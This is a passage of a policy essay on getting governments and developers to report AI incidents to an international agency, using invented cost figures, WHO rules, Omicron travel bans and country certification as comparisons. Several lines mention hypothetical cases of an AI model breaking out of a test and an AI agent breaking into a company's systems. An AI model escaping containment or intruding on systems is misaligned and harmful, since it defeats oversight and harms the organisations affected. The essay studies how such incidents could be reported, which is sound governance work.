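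The units are arbitrary, and nobody could measure a government's embarrassment this precisely. Decisions also depend on the perceived chance of being caught. A developer that thinks this chance is only 0.05 will conceal the incident unless the penalty is at least 200, even if the true chance is much higher.

A powerful state may believe that no other country would punish it. If L is zero, a greater chance of exposure makes no difference, and the benefit B has to reach 30 on its own. This is an extreme assumption, since journalists and opposition politicians can still embarrass the government, but it fits the United States or China better than a small country.

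### Penalties and promises that backfire

Fining developers for not reporting incidents leaves the agency no better informed if their government withholds the reports, as the second row of the table shows. Fines are still useful domestically, because officials learn about the incidents. Suppose developers report 60% of incidents and their government forwards half of those reports, so that the agency hears of 30%. A fine heavy enough to make developers report every incident would raise this only to 50%.

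Punishing governments can also go wrong by giving them a reason not to collect information. The government in the last row forwards reports and loses 30 because it would lose 50 on average by withholding them. If the agency punishes governments only for withholding what they knew, this government can avoid both losses by passing no reporting law and asking its developers no questions, since it would then have nothing to withhold.

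Suppose instead that the government would lose 200 on exposure whether or not it knew, with the chance of exposure still 0.25. A government that stayed ignorant would then lose 50 on average. It would do better to set up a reporting office and forward the reports, even if the office added 10 to the loss of 30 from forwarding. This rule would be harsh on a government whose developer had lied to it, so the agency could reduce the penalty for governments that had a reporting law and had seriously tried to enforce it.

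Governments may also promise to protect developers that report, and the effect depends on what the promise covers. If officials promise to keep trade secrets from competitors, the developer's loss from reporting (c) might fall from 10 to 7, and it would report even with the penalty for concealment (P) at 40. If they promise to shield the company from punishment, P might fall from 60 to 20. The developer would then expect to lose only 4 by concealing the incident, so the promise would remove its reason to report. A national champion may assume it has this protection even without an explicit promise.

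Leniency for the incident itself is safer, as long as the penalty for hiding it stays in place. The Australian committee's proposal to restrict how regulators use compulsory reports could work this way, because it would make reporting less risky without making concealment safer.

When a government forwards more reports, developers can respond by reporting less to it. A developer may report freely to officials who keep everything to themselves. If those officials start forwarding its reports to an agency whose members include rival states, c might rise from 10 to 15, and the penalty would have to rise from 60 to 75 to keep the developer reporting. An agency that persuades a government to forward more reports should therefore check whether developers have begun to send that government fewer.

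### When silence is bad news

An agency could assume the worst about any government that sends no report. This works in some situations. Suppose five governments have each run the same safety test on their country's leading AI model, with scores of 90, 75, 60, 40 and 20. The government with 90 publishes its score. The agency then knows that the other four scores are lower, so the government with 75 publishes too, because otherwise the agency may think its score is as bad as the rest. The governments with 60 and then 40 publish for the same reason. Only the worst score remains secret, and everyone can guess that it is bad. Economists call this unravelling.

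It depends on the agency knowing that a score exists and on the government being able to prove a good score easily. The American audit inspectors were in roughly this position because they knew that every listed company had audit papers.

Governments also withhold information for reasons other than guilt. Carnegie and Carson write in *Secrets in Global Governance* that some of the information Canada withheld in its aircraft dispute with Brazil could have helped to clear it. Publishing a company's financing terms or production costs would have helped its competitors, regardless of what the documents showed about subsidies. An agency that treated every refusal as proof of guilt would sometimes be wrong, and governments with legitimate reasons for secrecy would resent it.

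Incident reports are a much harder case, because the agency does not know whether there was anything to report. Suppose the agency has 100 member governments and 30 of them have a serious AI incident in a given quarter. Fifteen report it and 15 do not. Of the 85 silent members, 15, or about 18%, are hiding an incident. Before any reports arrived, the agency would have put the chance of an incident at 30% for each member, so silence makes a government look slightly less likely to have had one. If no government reported, the chance would stay at 30% and could not rise above it, because every government without an incident is silent too.

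The agency can change this by requiring every government to file a declaration each quarter, even if only to state that no incident occurred. Suppose 66 of the 70 governments without incidents do so and four forget. Of the 30 with incidents, 15 report them, eight falsely declare that they had none, and seven file nothing. Only 11 governments are now silent, and seven of them, almost two-thirds, had incidents.

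The eight false declarations would still mislead the agency. But a government that signs a false statement can hardly claim later that it misunderstood the definition of an incident, so it would probably lose more if the truth came out. That would increase L and place almost no burden on honest governments.

### A confidential place to report

Much of the risk of reporting comes from what other people might do with the information. Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government or company wants to share evidence that somebody broke a rule, or that it did not break one itself, but would be harmed if the details became public. In their example, Germany's release of drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

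Carnegie and Carson argue that removing the sensitive parts of a report is a poor solution, because the rest is less convincing when the sender has a reason to lie. They recommend that an international body receive the full details, check them, and share only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed procedures for this. American officials had long argued with the tribunal over classified evidence, but then gave it intelligence that helped it indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. Almost half of the international organizations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some process for handling confidential information. The International Monetary Fund, for example, sorts sensitive banking documents into three levels of secrecy.

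In the example, suppose that 15 of the government's cost of 30 comes from the fear that the agency will leak the report to a rival. If a trustworthy system removes 12 of this, k falls to 18, which is less than the expected loss of 20, so the government forwards the report. An agency could not achieve this just by promising secrecy. Carnegie and Carson stress that such bodies have to earn a reputation for keeping secrets, and a new agency would have none.

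The disclosure dilemma argument also applies less well to a home state than it first appears. A government faces this dilemma only if it has some reason to share the information, and it may have none when a report is damaging to its own national champion, even if it trusts the agency completely. Confidentiality would remove the government's best excuse for withholding the report, but the agency would still need a penalty or a benefit to make the government cooperate.

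A confidential channel may be valuable mainly because other governments could use it. A foreign intelligence service might learn that a developer's AI model had broken out of a test, but keep quiet to protect its source. If the service could safely tell the agency, the developer's home state would be more likely to be caught if it hid the incident.

The IAEA uses tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared nuclear sites, and judges for itself whether the tips are true. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) write in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the agency protected this material by having staff sign nondisclosure agreements, letting only a few of them see it, and punishing breaches. Governments could also brief the director general in private. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that protections like these make governments more willing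 to reveal what they know.

A government may report its rivals' incidents and hide those of its own developers. Carnegie and Carson accept that a confidentiality system cannot prevent this. This is a serious weakness for AI, since the countries best able to spy on foreign developers also have leading developers of their own. But if each of them reports on the others, the agency could still get a fairly full picture.

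Governments that discover a violation do not always want anyone to act on it. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an article on nuclear weapons, that publicity can weaken rules by revealing how many countries break them and making each violation look more threatening. States that understand this publicize violations selectively. A home state might therefore get away with withholding a report even after other governments have discovered the violation.

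### Reports that do not come from a government

Under the World Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, as amended in 2024, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international health emergency. Even if the government stays silent, Article 9 lets WHO consider reports from other sources, which could include doctors, journalists or researchers.

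WHO must assess such a report, tell the government involved, and try to get the report verified before acting. The government then has 24 hours to reply and provide the health information it has. WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the government declines and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Before the amendment, the text only allowed WHO to share this information, so the change makes it a little harder for a government to stall.

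Governments must also report some dangers outside their own territory. For instance, a country that finds an imported case of disease should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. A similar rule for AI would have required Australia to report the break-in by OpenAI's agent, whatever the United States did. The rule would work less well when the victim did not notice the intrusion. Australia did not notice this one until OpenAI wrote to it.

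The regulations also give governments a reason to report first. WHO generally may not share a government's notification with other countries until certain conditions are met, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread. Article 11 does not extend this protection to information that WHO receives from unofficial sources. A government that expects the news to come out anyway can therefore keep somewhat more control over it by notifying WHO first.

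If an AI agency had these powers, the freight company in the hypothetical case could write to it directly. The agency would then ask the home state about a specific break-in on a specific day, without first having to prove the company's account. The home state could no longer stay silent to imply that nothing had happened that quarter.

But WHO has little power to enforce its deadlines. It can offer to send experts but cannot require a government to accept them, and the regulations set no fine for a late or evasive reply. WHO must also normally disclose the source of an unofficial report, and may keep the source confidential only "where it is duly justified". An AI agency should probably protect sources unless there is a good reason not to, because often only a handful of a developer's employees will know about an incident.

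### The travel bans after Omicron

A government that reports promptly can face restrictions from other countries, as South Africa did in November 2021. After its scientists detected a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and the country announced it, several governments quickly banned travel from southern Africa. On 27 November, South Africa's foreign ministry called this "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill in detecting variants (Hassen, 2021). The ministry added that other countries had found new variants with no recent link to southern Africa, and that the reaction to them had been "starkly different" (The Washington Times, 2021).

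WHO urged governments to keep their borders open. It said travel restrictions might slightly slow the spread of the virus but placed a heavy burden on lives and livelihoods. Its regional director for Africa, Matshidiso Moeti, suggested that South Africa and Botswana deserved praise for raising the alarm. Michigan Public (2021) noted that travel bans might deter other countries, especially poorer ones, from reporting new strains.

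In the example's terms, the bans made B negative. The government that would lose 50 on average by withholding its report chooses to forward it. If it would also lose 25 from a travel ban for forwarding the report, the right-hand side of the condition falls from 50 to 25. This is below its cost of 30, so it withholds the report.

The warnings that travel bans would deter reporting were predictions, made within days of the bans. They are hard to test because nobody knows how many variants governments have chosen not to report. South Africa may also have had little to gain from silence, since travellers would have carried the variant to other countries with good laboratories, which would probably have identified it soon. A government hiding an AI incident could be much more confident that nobody else would find it, so similar treatment might do more to deter it from reporting.

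The governments that imposed the bans could fairly reply that they were trying to protect their people, not to punish anyone. Likewise, if a home state reports that an AI model has attacked outside companies, other countries may sensibly block that model until its developer has fixed it. But blocking the model harms the home state just as much, whatever the motive.

The agency could reduce the damage by asking members to limit such restrictions to the AI model concerned and to review them after a fixed period. It could also ask members to restrict similar models developed in countries that had reported nothing, if those models might have the same fault. A developer would then gain less if its government did not report.

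### Testing the remedies

Each main proposal changes a different part of the calculation. The table starts from the worst position in the example, where the developer expects to lose 8 by concealing an incident but would lose 10 by reporting it, and the government expects to lose 20 by withholding a report but would lose 30 by forwarding it. The size of each effect is invented.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Developer | Government | Does the agency learn? |
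|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit for early reports | B rises to 12 | Conceals (8 against 10) | Would forward (32 against 30) | No |
| Duplicate reports | The government has no decision to make | Conceals (8 against 10) | Cannot withhold | No |
| Duplicate reports with a higher fine | P also rises to 60 | Reports (12 against 10) | Cannot withhold | Yes |
| Confidential handling | c falls to 7 and k to 18 | Reports (8 against 7) | Forwards (20 against 18) | Yes |
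| Protected whistleblowers | q rises to 0.3 and r to 0.2 | Reports (12 against 10) | Forwards (40 against 30) | Yes |

Under duplicate reporting, a developer sends the same document to the agency and its own government at once, so the government gains nothing by filtering or sanitizing its copy. The government could still forbid developers from sending the agency a copy, using an export order like the one against Anthropic or a law like China's Data Security Law. Even if it allowed the copy, developers might fear foreign readers, which would raise c and call for a higher fine.

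A more modest version would probably survive these objections. The developer would send the full report to its government, and the agency would receive only a serial number and the date. Officials would find it hard to argue that a number was controlled technology. The agency would know that the report existed and could ask for it, so it could notice much more easily if the government withheld it. This would not help with incidents the developer never reported.

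The date would also make deadlines more useful. WHO's 24-hour deadline begins only once a government has assessed an event, so a government can gain time by assessing slowly. An AI agency could instead count from the date the developer files its report. A deadline changes little if missing it has no consequences, but it would still help officials who want to forward a report over another ministry's objections.

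Requiring the government to record why it made each redaction and who approved it would address sanitizing. Donors must similarly explain contested tied aid to the OECD in writing. A few agency staff could later compare a sample of the redaction records with the original reports on the government's premises. In the invented case, an official would have had to sign a statement that national security required removing the sentence about the nine hours the developer took to notice the break-in. Some officials would sign it, but others would probably restore the sentence.

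Whistleblowers are unusual because they can expose both a developer that hides an incident and a government that hides a report. Protecting them is also the hardest promise to keep, because the agency could keep an engineer's name secret but could not stop the engineer's own government from bringing charges. It could reduce the risk by never quoting a tip directly, and by asking many governments the same question when it suspected only one.

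If the agency rewarded governments for the number of reports they sent, they would send hundreds of trivial ones. It could instead reward early reporting, with the full benefit for a complete report within a few days, a smaller one within a month, and nothing once an outsider had revealed the incident. The last condition matters most, because it gives the government a reason to act before it knows whether anyone will find out. The discount that Airbus received for cooperating gave the company a similar incentive. A country with a good record could also earn lighter checks, like those that follow the IAEA's broader conclusion.

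### Certifying countries

Penalties are weak if the agency must first prove that a government withheld a particular report. The American matching rule for export credits and the threat to delist Chinese companies avoided this problem, because a refusal to share information could trigger either. A refusal is easy to see, so r is close to 1, and in the example a loss of just 30 would be enough.

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. It would set minimum standards with national regulators, then examine whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. The standards might require licences for large data centres and for companies that train the most powerful AI models. National regulators would continue to deal directly with the companies.

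Other governments would make the certificate valuable by banning imports of products that relied on AI from an uncertified country at any point in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to such a country. Belfield similarly proposes allowing only countries with a certified system of AI regulation to import the most advanced chips.

Aviation works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If American regulators conclude that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, they can bar all of its airlines from the United States. This gives the country a strong reason to improve, even though ICAO itself cannot punish it.

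Imposing sanctions is expensive, so countries usually hope that others will do it. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write the import and export bans into its own law to be certified. If a country lost its certificate, the bans would apply automatically, and any government that wanted to avoid them would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

They cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is encouraging, but adopting recommendations is easier than catching money launderers, and the Task Force assesses separately whether countries' controls work in practice.

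### A certified country can still edit a report

A certificate would show that a country had suitable laws and a competent regulator, but not that officials had forwarded a particular incident report in full. Trager and colleagues consider it an advantage that the regulator sits between companies and the international agency, because it acts as a "firewall" that keeps companies' secrets from reaching international staff unnecessarily. But the regulator could also withhold incident information that the agency needed.

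Some countries might let the international body monitor their companies directly. Trager and colleagues include this option mainly for states that cannot afford a capable regulator. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of an elevator company. A notice that the building's owner had inspected the elevator would be less credible. But a government with a national champion to protect would be among the least likely to ask for direct monitoring.

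A better reply is to make honest reporting part of the certificate and check it by sampling. Suppose a government forwards 50 incident reports in a year, and the agency picks ten at random to compare with the developers' originals. A government that edited one report would have a 20% chance of being caught. If being caught meant a loss of 200, its expected loss would be 40, more than the 30 it would save by editing the report. If it edited three reports, its chance of being caught would rise to about 50%.

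Sampling would not catch a report that the government never forwarded, unless the agency also had serial numbers from the developers. The penalty would also have to be believable. Nobody would expect the agency to cut a country off from the world's AI markets over one missing paragraph, so it would need to respond to a single edited report with smaller steps first, such as a public warning or more frequent checks.

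### Countries that are too large to exclude

Import bans work best against a country that needs other countries' markets more than they need its products. Few governments could ban everything that relied on American AI, because their own hospitals, banks and software companies would suffer. If each government had to enforce the ban to keep its certificate, many might prefer to give it up. Trager and colleagues recognize that if a few key markets withdrew, others could follow.

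Aviation is less reassuring on this point than on others. The United States uses access to its market to make other countries meet the standards, so the system's success is little evidence of who could make the United States meet them.

Chip controls have the same weakness. Belfield points out that many steps in producing AI chips depend on between one and three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. This gives a great deal of power to the countries where the chip supply companies are based, and several of the most important companies are American. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from a small country that filtered its reports, but the small country could not make the same threat if the United States filtered its own.

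Supporters of certification can reply that governments could penalize a single AI model or developer instead of a whole country. They could suspend the model, or bar the developer from public contracts, until the home state produced the missing report. The threat would be believable because a ban on one product would do little harm to the country imposing it. The developer would also have a reason to press its own government for disclosure, as Chinese companies did when they faced delisting. This would work best where customers could easily switch to a competitor.

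Trager and colleagues also suggest that a smaller group of like-minded countries could begin without the others. Its members would trust each other with more information and could agree on rules faster. The arrangement might not need a treaty, which could be an advantage because the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements, according to *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies. But a group without the United States would receive no official reports on most of the leading developers, and a group without China would give Washington a reason to hold back.

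The remaining option is to offer a large state something it wants. Wasil and colleagues found that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies encourage countries to take part by helping them with peaceful technology. Such help would hardly tempt a country that already leads in AI, but that country might want to know what was going wrong in its rival's laboratories. The agency could let each government read other countries' confidential reports only while its own reporting was complete. If the US government valued China's reports at 20 and everyone else's at 12, its benefit would be 32, which exceeds the cost of 30 even without any threat of punishment.

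Such an exchange would be fragile. If Beijing stopped reporting, Washington's benefit would fall to 12, and Washington would probably stop too. Each side would also have to trust the other's reports, so the agency would still need sampling, serial numbers and sources outside government.
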